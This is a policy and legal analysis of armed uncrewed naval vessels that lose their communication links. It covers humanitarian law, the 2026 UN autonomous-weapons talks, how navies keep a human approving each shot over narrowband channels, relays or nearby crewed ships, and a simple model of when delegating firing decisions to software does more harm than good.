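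The type of target affects how long such a judgement stays valid. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats warships as military objectives "by nature". Other objects become targets only because of their purpose, use or location, and can lose that status. The paper gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Similarly, a merchant ship might land troops in the morning and carry ordinary cargo by the afternoon, but a USV that lost contact at noon would still be using the morning's information.

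The ICRC proposes a rule that would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. This is not existing law, but it is close to how forces have mostly used these weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that these weapons already attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent or excluded, and often under human supervision. A USV that had lost contact in a shipping lane would be near civilians and without human supervision.

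### A merchant ship enters the target area

Suppose the commander's picture at 14:00 shows the frigate alone, and she lets order 417 stand until 14:20 even if contact fails. The link drops at 14:03. A container ship with 25 people aboard, which was 15 km from the frigate at 14:00, enters the circle at about 14:08. By 14:12 the ship is 1 km from the frigate, and the USV hasn't fired yet.

The frigate is still a lawful target, and a civilian ship nearby doesn't by itself make the attack unlawful. But the missile has to hit the right ship. A container ship can return a much stronger radar echo than a frigate, so a simple seeker might turn towards it. If the missile can't reliably distinguish between two ships 1 km apart, the attack may fail the test of distinction.

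Proportionality needs a new judgement too. At 14:00 the commander expected no civilian deaths. If the missile now has a 1 in 5 chance of hitting the container ship, and a hit would kill five people on average, the expected toll is one death. Software can do that multiplication if somebody supplies the probabilities. It is much harder for software to decide whether one expected death is excessive compared with the advantage of sinking this frigate today, because the answer depends on the wider battle. A News reports that the UN human rights office has raised concerns about machines making the complex assessments that the law requires.

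If the USV's sensors detect the container ship, the simplest precaution is for the original order to tell the USV to hold fire if any other vessel comes within 2 km of the frigate. The commander then makes the legal judgement in advance, and the software only measures a distance. This rule will sometimes stop an attack that a person would have found lawful, and an enemy who guessed it could keep the frigate close to merchant traffic. But software can apply it much more easily than "fire unless the harm would be excessive".

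If the sensors miss the container ship, its safety depends on what the commander checked at 14:00. The table shows the estimated area she would have to search to be confident that no merchant ship could come within 2 km of the frigate before the missile arrived. The estimates assume that the frigate moves at 15 metres a second, merchant ships move at 10, and the missile flies for 200 seconds.

| | Order valid for 5 minutes | Order valid for 20 minutes |
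|---|---|---|
| Latest impact | 14:08:20 | 14:23:20 |
| Farthest the frigate can be from its 14:00 position | 7.5 km | 13 km |
| Distance a merchant ship can cover | 5 km | 14 km |
| Radius to search, including the 2 km margin | 14.5 km | 29 km |
| Area to search | 660 km² | 2,640 km² |
| Other vessels, at one per 100 km² | About 7 | About 26 |

The container ship was well inside the larger radius. A commander who gave the USV a 20-minute order but looked only at a close-up picture of the frigate would struggle to show that she took every feasible precaution. With a 5-minute order, the USV could not have fired after 14:05, when the container ship was still outside the circle.

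The commander might also learn about the container ship from another source, such as a patrol aircraft. She would then know that the facts had changed, so the duty to cancel would plainly apply, but she could not carry it out. Her best defence would be that she had good reason to think the area would stay empty. That could be persuasive in mid-ocean but not near a busy shipping route, where it would be difficult to justify an order that stays in force after contact is lost.

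Every warship already fires missiles that nobody can recall, so the law evidently tolerates some loss of control during an attack. But the missile's flight lasts 200 seconds, and order 417 could also leave the decision beyond recall for 17 minutes before launch. No treaty rule cited here sets a limit between those two figures. The ICRC acknowledged in the 2026 debate that the draft measures set no precise maximum for time or area.

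### Can a ship with nobody aboard be a warship?

Even a well-planned attack could be unlawful if the USV has no right to make it. Article 29 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to have a commander and a crew. A USV's commander can be elsewhere, but it is disputed whether people who aren't aboard can count as its crew.

On a strict reading, a crew has to be on the ship, so no USV qualifies as a warship. A looser reading would accept a remote crew as long as identified people command the vessel and answer for what it does. Losing contact makes the looser reading harder to defend, because nobody can command a USV through a dead link, whereas a destroyer captain who switches off the radios still commands the ship from the bridge. Still, it would be odd for a vessel's legal status to change every time its antenna failed, and the officer in charge remains responsible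 for it while the link is down.

The dispute matters because, on the traditional view, only warships have the right to attack at sea. If that view is correct and a USV isn't a warship, it couldn't lawfully attack even a lone enemy frigate in its own right. A navy might answer that the USV is only a weapon or remote launcher of the destroyer that controls it, so the destroyer makes the attack. That argument would work for the US Navy's "adjunct magazines" when they sail in a group, but not for a vessel that operates independently under a control centre ashore. The Navy can't easily avoid the problem by putting a few sailors aboard, because Congress has required the first batch of its new craft to operate without human support systems.

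Legal manuals can support either reading, but they can't make it binding. The US Commander's Handbook is guidance for American officers. Experts wrote the Newport Manual and the San Remo Manual, which is being updated. A court might give weight to any of them, but only states could change what Article 29 requires.

### What the United Nations talks settled

The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted elements of a possible agreement by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting. The elements are non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and Washington had sought flexibility in how the text dealt with human judgement.

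The group agreed that people have to stay in control in some sense. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, lists a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the ICRC's August paper confirms that the earlier draft contained these requirements. Predictability and reliability matter especially for a ship out of contact, since nobody can correct its mistakes.

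Hours before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the description depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' purpose. The American directive's classification is instead based on how people intend to use a weapon. A USV launcher with dormant target-selection software could therefore fit the Geneva description while the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

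The chair also distinguished, much as the American directive does, between a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses for itself. This distinction does not depend on whether the link works. A weapon that chooses within a class meets the description, while order 417, which names one frigate, seems to fall outside it.

One proposal came close to a lost-link rule by requiring people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout a system's operation. Taken literally, this would have barred a USV from attacking once its operators could no longer reach it. Singapore objected that the wording implied constant human control, which it called impossible to put into practice, and gave the example of air defence, where a person may have only seconds to intervene. The objection is fair for a fast missile, but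 it gives no reason to exempt an attack on a frigate, where a person has minutes to intervene.

Other governments also argued for control exercised in advance. Israel said human judgement could take the form of system design, operating limits and decisions at activation, without continuous supervision. Canada said the necessary actions could come before or during an attack. Bangladesh, however, warned against letting human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control, and that the text allowed autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a person had already authorised. These are national positions, not agreed interpretations, but they suggest several governments would accept a USV firing out of contact under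 limits set beforehand.

The December 2025 draft was closer to the mechanism of 1907. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can deactivate, neutralise or destroy themselves. A USV with a heartbeat timer on its launcher would have met this provision. But the "and/or" also allowed a state to rely solely on a remote off switch, which jamming would defeat. The draft also called for limits on duration, area and the number of engagements. By the time of the later debate, the chair's text no longer included the limit on engagements, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Neither the chair's summary of the September text nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions a rule on lost communications.

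The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Its members gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for one. The CCW's 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement despite such a majority, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. A binding rule on lost links therefore looks unlikely by 2028.

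## Can a person keep the decision when the satellite link is poor?

A person can often keep the decision to fire, because an order uses only a tiny fraction of a broadband link's capacity. Giving that person enough evidence to decide well is harder. A navy can send less evidence, send it by another route, or move the person closer to the target. The US Navy's plans from 2025 and 2026 rely mainly on controlling uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) from crewed ships nearby. Few public test results exist for any of these methods.

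### A short approval on a narrowband channel

An approval can fit into 256 bits. In one hypothetical format of that size, half the bits are an authentication code that the commander's equipment computes from the order and a secret key.

| Content | Bits |
|---|---|
| Ship's identity | 12 |
| Order number | 24 |
| Target's track number | 16 |
| Centre of the permitted area | 48 |
| Radius of the area | 7 |
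| Expiry time, in minutes since the start of the month | 16 |
| Launches allowed | 3 |
| Rule if contact fails | 2 |
| Authentication code | 128 |

At 2.4 kilobits a second, this message takes about 0.1 seconds to send. Even if error correction and addressing made it four times as long, it would take less than half a second. A protected channel can run at this rate, and the low rate helps it resist jamming. But the person approving the shot still needs evidence about the target, which takes much longer to send on the same channel.

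| Message | Size | Time at 2.4 kilobits/s |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 256 bits | 0.1 s |
| One track | 100 bytes | 0.3 s |
| Small picture of the target | 20 kilobytes | 67 s |
| Full image | 200 kilobytes | 11 minutes |
| Ten seconds of video at 2 megabits/s | 2.5 megabytes | 2 hours 19 minutes |

The channel could deliver 6,250 approvals in the time it takes to send one full image. A slow channel therefore doesn't prevent a hurried commander from approving shots at targets she hasn't seen.

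None of the public accounts of USV firings cited earlier mentions a narrowband channel. In a trial of the Marine Corps' Long-Range Unmanned Surface Vessel, the prototype directed itself to a patrol area and fired munitions at simulated maritime targets, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. A craft that steers itself leaves more of a low-bandwidth link free for orders and evidence. But the testers collected no survivability data, and DOT&E put its other observations on effectiveness in a classified report, so the public results don't establish whether an order would get through under attack.

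The cryptographic keys may be harder to manage than the radio equipment. A ship with the wrong key rejects genuine orders, however strong the signal is. Every commander who might take over a ship needs a valid key, and the navy has to cancel the keys aboard a captured ship without locking out the rest of the fleet.

### Tracks and selected pictures

A ship can send a track first, then a small image cropped around the target, and the full image only if the commander asks for it. If the target fills a tenth of the frame, cropping reduces a 200-kilobyte image to roughly 20 kilobytes. The positions of ten nearby vessels add 1,000 bytes. Together, these take about 70 seconds to send on the slowest channel, compared with 11 minutes for the full image.

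The saving comes from discarding the target's surroundings. The smaller package shows the commander only the vessels that the software found, so she cannot spot a ferry it missed, as she might in the full image. If the software misses each vessel 5 per cent of the time, independently, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten is missing from her chart. The ship could reduce this risk by adding a very coarse picture of the whole scene, which at 5 kilobytes would take another 17 seconds to send.

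The US Joint Staff's 2025 demonstration, in which one boat's contact message set off a joint manoeuvre, is the best public evidence that boats can work with such short reports. Galdorisi's account in AFCEA doesn't describe a person using that message to judge an attack, so it is better evidence for communication between machines than for remote approval. He also writes that software can learn to recognise vessels with "far greater speed and accuracy than human analysts", but gives no figures. The claim about speed is easy to believe, but the one about accuracy needs testing with decoys, bad weather and merchant ships that look like warships.

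Galdorisi thinks navies can buy most of the necessary technology commercially, so the main drawback may be that each request for another look takes time and makes the ship transmit again. In its July 2025 solicitation for the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, the Navy asked for vessels that would automatically adjust their radio emissions to the mission requirements sent to them. A commander could use such a setting to let the ship send short tracks but not pictures near an enemy. She would then have the least evidence when the ship was most likely to need a decision.

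### Several satellite networks

A ship with terminals for more than one satellite network can switch when one fails. Software aboard measures each link's delay and losses, then sends pictures over the fastest one that works. The commander can send the same 256-bit approval over every network at once, and the ship acts on the first valid copy and ignores the others.

Sending copies also avoids the delay of switching links. If the ship takes 20 seconds to recognise a failure and another 10 to connect elsewhere, it has used about half of the 59 seconds available in the earlier missile-defence example. Pictures are too large to duplicate on a narrowband channel, so they still have to wait for the switch.

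The research ship in the Kiel Fjord ran Starlink and two mobile phone networks together, though near the coast and without jamming. The boats affected by the August 2025 outage off California had no adequate alternative. The U.S. Navy has designed and bought common enclosures for communications and computing equipment on its small USVs, with room for expansion. These should make it easier to add a second terminal, but the Navy doesn't specify in its description which networks they support or how quickly a boat can switch between them.

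A shared cause, such as false navigation signals or a damaged control centre, can still disable both networks. If each network has a 10 per cent chance of failing during an attack and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 per cent of attacks. If half of each network's failures come from a shared cause, both fail in about 5 per cent of attacks, so the second network only halves the risk of losing the link.

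The extra terminals also need deck space, power and a clear view of the sky. Power should be a minor problem on larger vessels, since the 2025 solicitation called for up to 75 kilowatts for each container on its basic design. Space is harder to find on a 16-foot boat. The operator may also not notice when the ship switches from broadband to narrowband, because the last picture may stay on the screen and look current. The display should therefore show the picture's age beside the control for approving a shot.

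### Relays in the air and at sea

A relay receives a message and sends it on, which lets a commander reach a ship beyond her own radio horizon without a satellite. The higher the relay, the greater the distance it can cover. A boat with an antenna 2 metres above the water can reach a destroyer's antenna at 16 metres from about 22 km away. If the destroyer raises a tethered drone to 100 metres, the range increases to about 47 km. An aircraft at 18,000 metres could in principle connect two ships more than 1,100 km apart.

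Keeping an aircraft in place is expensive. The Department of the Navy's *Unmanned Campaign Framework* (2021) reports that the Navy's high-altitude surveillance drones provided more than 35,000 hours of maritime coverage over a little more than ten years. Even if only one drone flew at a time, that is about 40 per cent of the hours in a decade. These were surveillance flights, so they are evidence that the drones have endurance, but not that they can relay orders to fire. A navy that needed continuous coverage would have to rotate several aircraft and keep spares.

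Relays on ships last longer but cover much less distance. *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Gassler and Trinque, 2026) lists communication relays among the payloads that the Navy could put in standard shipping containers. Rebecca Gassler heads the Navy's purchasing of robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque directs its surface warfare division. Their statement describes a plan and gives no test results for these relays.

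A chain of ships with antennas at 16 metres would need about 30 relays to cover 1,000 km. If each relay worked 99 per cent of the time and there was no alternative route, the whole chain would work only 74 per cent of the time. In the transcript of an April hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), Gassler puts the cost of roughly 70 medium USVs at about $6.2 billion, including upkeep over a five-year life. At that price, about $89 million each, 30 relay vessels would cost around $2.7 billion. Ship relays therefore make more sense for extending a battle group's network by a few hops than for replacing a satellite across an ocean.

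If an enemy shoots down the only relay aircraft, every ship that depends on it is cut off. A mesh with several routes can survive the loss of one relay. The three boats in the 2025 demonstration used a mesh, but Galdorisi gives no distance and doesn't mention jamming. A relay that passes messages up to a satellite still depends on the satellite link. If the commander and the ship share a key that the relay doesn't hold, an enemy who captures the relay can block or delay an order but can't forge one.

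### A small crew for combat

If people aboard can see the target and launch the weapons by hand, they can fire without a link. The ship could cross the ocean uncrewed and take on a small team before a battle.

The Navy considered having people aboard some of its USVs, but mainly for tasks other than weapons release. Burgess reports in *Navy Discusses Plans for Limited Optional Manning for Large and Medium USVs* that in January 2021 Captain Pete Small, then the programme manager, expected the medium vessel to have a pilot house for leaving port, refuelling and anchoring, but no berths. The large vessel would have accommodation for people to look after the payload, provide security or run tests. USNI News' *Navy* reported that large USVs would need small crews for several years. None of this tested whether an embarked team could take over the firing decision after a link failed.

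The 2025 solicitation still listed room for eight people for up to 14 days, but only in its lowest category of desired features and not on the smallest design. The basic design had to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes just over four days. A team that rode that distance out and back would have less than six of its 14 days in the combat area. If the eight people worked in three shifts, two or three would be on duty at a time to judge targets, repair machinery and watch for boarders.

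Putting a crew aboard also removes much of the reason for building an uncrewed ship. The ship then needs berths, food, water and lifesaving equipment, and an enemy that sinks it can kill people. Putting the team aboard only at the last moment avoids some of these problems, but a boat or helicopter has to reach the ship in rough seas, perhaps under fire. The team would have good evidence about what was nearby, but without a link it might not know that a friendly submarine or merchant convoy had entered the area.

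Congress had required the first batch of the Modular Attack Surface Craft to operate without human support systems. The Navy has since cancelled that craft and replaced it with a family of medium USVs. Because the restriction names the cancelled craft, its wording leaves unclear whether it would prevent berths on the new vessels.

### Control from a crewed ship nearby

A crewed ship within about 33 km can control a USV by direct radio, without a satellite or a distant headquarters. The fleet commander first has to delegate engagement authority to an officer aboard that ship. The officer can then combine the USV's reports with data from the crewed ship's own sensors, so a low-bandwidth link matters less.

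Gassler and Trinque write that the Navy plans for crewed ships to "assure command and control" of robotic systems in the most challenging combat conditions. Trinque told senators that this approach combines local autonomy with the accountability of command at sea. Both statements describe intentions. The 2025 solicitation allowed a control station either ashore or on another vessel, so the Navy has not ruled out remote control from land.

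Incompatible control software is a practical obstacle. Small's 2022 slides describe the Navy's older control systems as "one to one", not interoperable, and not integrated into ships or shore centres. A destroyer with the right radio might therefore be unable to control a particular USV. The Navy planned common software to fix this, and the 2025 solicitation called for a station that could control several vessels.

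Shared control software may also have suffered because no single ship programme was responsible for the whole problem. According to GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the Navy's focus on individual platforms could hide how widely it needed a particular enabling technology, and uncrewed systems competed with traditional ships for money. GAO finished the underlying work in March 2025. The Navy has since moved much of this buying under Gassler's office, which may help, but the move doesn't show that a destroyer can take over an armed USV in battle.

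Evidence from sea covers only parts of the arrangement. In March 2025 the Navy launched several small GARC boats from ships under way, which is some evidence that crewed ships can bring small USVs with them, but not evidence of weapons control. The Saildrone missile launches at RIMPAC 2026 involved a carrier strike group, but public accounts don't show that the operator was aboard one of its ships.

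If the crewed ship stays close to the USV, an enemy that finds the USV may soon threaten the crewed ship too, since a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 25 km in about 83 seconds. The officer controlling the USV may also be defending her own ship when she has to decide whether the USV should fire. If the crewed ship sinks or has to leave, a second ship needs the right software, keys and authority to take over. A helicopter relay can put more distance between the crewed ship and the USV, but the link then depends on the helicopter.

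### USVs that only carry missiles

A nearby crewed ship can take over most of the engagement and use the USV as an extra missile launcher. The crewed ship, or an aircraft working with it, finds and tracks the target. An officer on the crewed ship decides to attack, and the ship's combat system sends the USV a target, launch instructions and an authenticated order. The USV checks the order, fires, and reports whether the missile left the launcher.

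A news report in the forum thread *USN 'Ghost Fleet' Large Unmanned Surface Vessel (LUSV)* describes Admiral Mike Gilday's plan, when he was head of the Navy, for a large USV to carry missiles that a crewed ship could launch remotely. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program* suggests the idea has survived the change of programme. It notes that a medium USV with a few Mk 70 container launchers could carry a limited salvo like a destroyer's, provided other platforms supplied target acquisition, guidance and combat systems.

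The table compares what has to cross the link between the USV and the person who approves the attack.

| Task | USV finds its own target | USV only carries missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the target | Tracks and pictures from the USV | Nothing from the USV |
| Ordering the launch | Approval | Approval and target data |
| Confirming the launch | Status report | Status report |
| Redirecting the missile in flight | New orders, if the USV relays them | New orders, if the USV relays them |
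| Judging the result | Pictures from the USV | Nothing, if other sensors can see the target |

The main benefit is that the USV no longer has to send pictures. It can keep its radar off and transmit very little, which makes it harder to find. If the target data fit into a 100-byte track, sending them and the 256-bit approval takes less than half a second in total at 2.4 kilobits a second. A long land-attack route would require more data, but planners could load it before the ship sailed.

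The equipment is partly proven. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Sets Sights on Fleet-Wide Family of Unmanned Ships* reports that USVs have carried Mk 70 launchers in fleet trials, and Ranger fired an SM-6 in 2021. At the April 2026 hearing, Trinque said that each new container would have a standard data connection to its host vessel. The Senate Armed Services Committee transcript also records a plan to spend $1.5 billion on the containerised equipment alone, and to buy the technology that links it to the vessels. That connection lets a container receive an order from the USV, but the order must first reach the USV from the crewed ship.

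Trinque wants to put existing systems in the containers because the Navy's earlier attempt at interchangeable equipment, on the littoral combat ship, combined too many new things at once. This is a sensible way to lower the risk with the launchers and missiles. Remote firing under jamming is newer, and the public accounts of these trials don't report a test of it.

Jamming can still stop the launch order, the status report or a correction to the missile in flight. The USV also needs an accurate fix on its own position, because a missile launched with an inaccurate starting position may fly to the wrong place even if the crewed ship's target data are perfect. The USV also needs enough working sensors to detect a fishing boat beside the launcher, even though the officer makes the main judgement elsewhere.

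The arrangement works best when the crewed ship can see the target itself. If a missile is heading for a destroyer, the destroyer's own radar can track it, and an officer can order an interceptor from a USV 10 km away with a very short message. Attacking a frigate 50 km away is harder, because a radar 16 metres above the water can't see a 16-metre mast beyond about 33 km. The destroyer then needs target information from an aircraft, a satellite or another ship. If jamming cuts off that information, the officer can still send the USV permission to fire in a fraction of a second, but may not know enough about the target to justify it.

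## Do poor links push navies to delegate the decision to fire?

Poor links give a navy a reason to let an armed uncrewed ship choose its own targets, but there is little public evidence that any navy has done so because of them. In Ukraine, jamming has helped spread software that steers a drone into a target a person has already chosen, which delegates much less than letting the drone choose the target. Navies also have reasons to automate firing that would remain even with a perfect link, such as fast missiles and a shortage of operators.

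### From approving every shot to letting the ship choose

A commander who expects to lose contact with an armed ship can delegate part of the decision to fire to the ship's software and keep the rest. The table lists the arrangements roughly from least to most freedom for the software.

| Arrangement | What a person chooses | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every shot | The target and the moment | The aim |
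| Named target | One particular vessel | When to fire, within the order's limits |
| Specific group | A particular set of vessels | Which of them to attack, and when |
| Class of target | A type of vessel, an area and a time | Which vessels belong to the type, and which to attack |
| Self-defence only | The criteria for a threat | Whether something is attacking, and when to fire back |
| Machine selection after lost contact | Targets while the link works, and criteria for afterwards | Targets once the link drops |

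In Order 417, the hypothetical order to fire one missile at a frigate, the commander specifies the target and leaves only the timing to the software. If she selects a group of four ships instead, the software also picks which one to attack. She should therefore exclude from the group any ship she wants to spare, such as one carrying prisoners.

When the commander specifies a class of target, such as "any missile boat", she may never have seen the vessels it covers, and the software determines which ones fit. This is a much larger change, though not a new one. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, and Just Security calls it arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Software can identify a radar partly by its signal, but to recognise a missile boat with its radar off, it has to rely on shape or behaviour.

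If a group scatters, as in the earlier tank example, it can become a class of targets without anyone changing the order. According to Just Security, letting the drones hunt for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones then broke the law.

Self-defence is hard to rank because it covers few targets, but the software makes the whole decision, often in seconds. Machine selection after lost contact differs from the other arrangements because the ship gains freedom to fire when its radio link fails, and a failed link is no evidence about the target. This is true whether the commander's permission is narrow or broad.

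### Why jamming could push a navy to delegate

Suppose a navy's USVs hold their fire whenever they lose contact, and an enemy works this out. The enemy can then protect its ships with a jammer, which may cost less than missile defences and needs no ammunition. It buys more jammers, the USVs lose contact more often, and the navy gets less use from its missiles. If the USVs would fire without contact, jamming would achieve less and the enemy might spend its money on something else. The navy therefore has a reason to let them do so, and to make sure the enemy knows it.

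CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues more broadly for autonomy in all uncrewed systems. It calls the operator's link a "tether" and warns that most drones, ground robots and USVs become useless when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts it. It urges the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now, partly because Russia is already learning from combat.

This exaggerates the problem for larger USVs, since Sea Hunter could complete a mission with nobody steering. The paper treats steering, navigating, identifying targets and firing as if they all needed one continuous link, although a ship may need it for only some of them. It is also inconsistent about Russia, stating in one passage that nobody has fielded full autonomy on a weapon and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The urgency of the paper's advice depends partly on which statement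 is true.

### The comparison with a captain out of contact

Supporters of delegation can point out that navies have long let captains act on earlier orders when they can't reach headquarters, as submarine captains routinely do. If a captain may sink an enemy ship under last week's orders, it seems odd to forbid an uncrewed ship to do the same when an enemy jams its link.

The comparison supports some delegation. Navies evidently accept attacks that headquarters learns about only afterwards, so an order like 417 isn't objectionable merely because nobody ashore can watch the launch. The comparison gives less support to letting a machine choose targets, because a captain uses judgement as well as following orders.

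In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. By most accounts, its captain thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Software instructed to return fire might have classified the charges as an attack, while the officers could ask whether an attack was the best explanation and what would follow if they were wrong.

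People also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. A fair comparison therefore needs the error rates of people and software under the same conditions. Software may well do better at some tasks, such as measuring an aircraft's height and speed. But a captain who misreads a situation does so on only one ship. USVs with the same software may all make the same mistake, so an enemy who finds a decoy that fools one USV could use it against the whole fleet.

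A captain has a crew to protect, which can justify firing at a probable attacker before the evidence is complete. A USV has nobody aboard to save, so it can more often wait for more evidence, unless crewed ships depend on its weapons. A navy can also question a captain about a wrongful attack and put the captain on trial, but after a USV's mistake it has to investigate the people who wrote the orders, approved the software and sent the ship.

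### How a navy could resist the push

A navy can give USVs with vulnerable links jobs that don't require a decision to fire. TWZ's *Navy's Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* reports that the US Navy first planned to use the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which it later cancelled, mainly for surveillance and targeting, countering enemy surveillance, and information operations. This restriction might not have lasted, because the design also pointed to missile strikes later on, and a navy that buys a missile-carrying ship will want to use its missiles.

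A navy can also accept that some ships will not fire. That does little harm if the target is a fuel depot that will still be there tomorrow, but a lot if a destroyer needs the USV's interceptors within a minute. Jamming also puts the enemy at risk, because a powerful jammer reveals its position and some missiles can home in on the signal. The reward for jamming may therefore be smaller than the one assumed in the incentive argument.

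Better links reduce the benefit of delegating the decision to fire without changing who makes it. The American drone maker Skydio improved its links after Russian jamming defeated its X2, which used fixed frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the company's later X10D can resist jamming and navigate without GPS. The X10D is mainly a scout, so Skydio didn't have to decide whether it should attack by itself. Short protected orders, relays and nearby crewed ships could similarly help USVs stay in contact with their operators.

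At a minimum, a navy should avoid any rule that gives a ship more freedom to fire when interference begins. Under such a rule, an enemy, or a third party that wanted to start a war, could jam a USV near a ferry and wait for it to fire on the ferry by mistake. An accidental outage could also trigger the rule. If the two dozen boats caught in the August 2025 Starlink outage off California had been armed and operating under it, they could all have started choosing targets at once.

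A commander who trusts software to choose targets in one area can let it do so for fixed hours, whether or not the link works. If she doesn't trust it while she can watch and intervene, she has even less reason to trust it when she can't. A supporter of the rule might point out that she needs the software only when she can't decide for herself, but that need doesn't make the software more accurate.

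### An illustrative model

A simple calculation separates the need for the software from its accuracy. All of its values are invented. Assume that a USV asks a person about every attack when its link works, and that without a link it either holds fire or lets software decide. Delegation to the machine then adds, on average:

gain = q × [(1 − e)v − ec]

Here q is the probability that the ship has no link when it finds something to attack, and e is the share of the software's attacks that hit the wrong target. A correct attack has value v, and a wrong one causes a loss of c. The term in square brackets is the average value of one attack by the software, which is zero when e = v ÷ (v + c).

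With v = 1 and c = 50, one wrongful attack cancels out 50 correct ones. The gain is then positive only if e is below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent.

| Share of attacks that are wrong (e) | Average value of an attack | Gain if q = 0.1 | Gain if q = 0.5 | Gain if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 0.745 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1 per cent | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 per cent | −0.02 | −0.002 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
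| 5 per cent | −1.55 | −0.16 | −0.78 | −1.40 |

Poor links change the size of the gain from delegation but not its sign. If 5 per cent of the software's attacks are wrong, an increase in q from 0.1 to 0.9 makes delegation nine times as harmful. An officer who argues that the ships have to decide for themselves because the jamming is now so bad has left out the most important number, the software's error rate.

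A poor link can still push a navy to develop the software. Suppose good software, with e at 1 per cent, costs 10 units to build and test, and the navy expects 100 engagements. The software pays for itself only if the link is absent in more than about 20 per cent of them.

The threshold also depends heavily on c. If a wrong attack does only 10 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the software can be wrong in up to 9 per cent of attacks. If it does 500 times as much, the limit is 0.2 per cent. This helps to explain why navies may accept more autonomy against mines, where a mistake might mean blowing up a rock. In a request for mine-clearing systems for the US Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was open to both "fully autonomous" systems and those with an operator in the loop.

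The model leaves out a lot. It assigns a value of zero to missing a chance to attack, but the navy may get another. If it would get another chance half the time, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. If holding fire means losing a ship, v should be higher, and the software can make more mistakes before delegation becomes the worse choice.

The model also treats e as independent of the jamming. An enemy who jams the link may also falsify the ship's position and put out decoys, so the software may make more errors when the navy is relying on it. If the software is wrong in 1 per cent of attacks in quiet conditions and 4 per cent under jamming, the value of an attack drops from 0.49 to −1.04.

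The rule about the sign can also fail, because the enemy may jam less if jamming no longer stops the USVs from firing. Suppose people with a working link are wrong in 1 per cent of attacks, so each of their engagements is worth 0.49, while the software is wrong in 5 per cent, so each of its engagements is worth −1.55. If the USVs hold fire without contact, the enemy jams half of all engagements, and the average value is 0.245. If the USVs fire anyway, the enemy jams only a tenth, and the average is 0.9 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 1.55, or about 0.29.

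In that case delegation is worthwhile even though the software's own attacks do more harm than good, because those attacks become rare. This is a serious argument for delegation, but it holds only if the enemy knows about the policy and responds by jamming less. If the enemy carried on jamming half of all engagements, the average would fall to −0.53. An enemy might even welcome the policy, because it would gain a propaganda victory if a USV sank a neutral ship.

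The model assumes that the link either works or doesn't, so it doesn't cover degraded links. When a poor link carries only the software's label for a target, the commander will repeat most of the software's mistakes. The software can therefore end up making much of the decision even though a person still approves every shot.

Finally, c is an average, and a few mistakes, such as an attack that brought another country into the war, could be far worse than the rest. The law also differs from the model, because 50 lawful attacks don't make an unlawful one acceptable.

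### How often would software attack the wrong ship?

The share of attacks that are wrong can be much higher than the manufacturer's stated error rate. Suppose an area contains 2 enemy missile boats and 98 civilian vessels, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. On average, it labels 1.9 missile boats and 4.9 civilian vessels as targets. If it attacks them all, about 72 per cent of its attacks are on civilian vessels.

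To get below the 2 per cent threshold, the software would have to mistake fewer than about 1 in 2,600 civilian vessels for a missile boat. If the same area held only 2 civilian vessels, the original software would be wrong in 5 per cent of its attacks. The commander's choice of area can therefore matter as much as the quality of the software. Most merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio, which would help the software recognise them, but many small boats don't, and a warship can broadcast a false identity.

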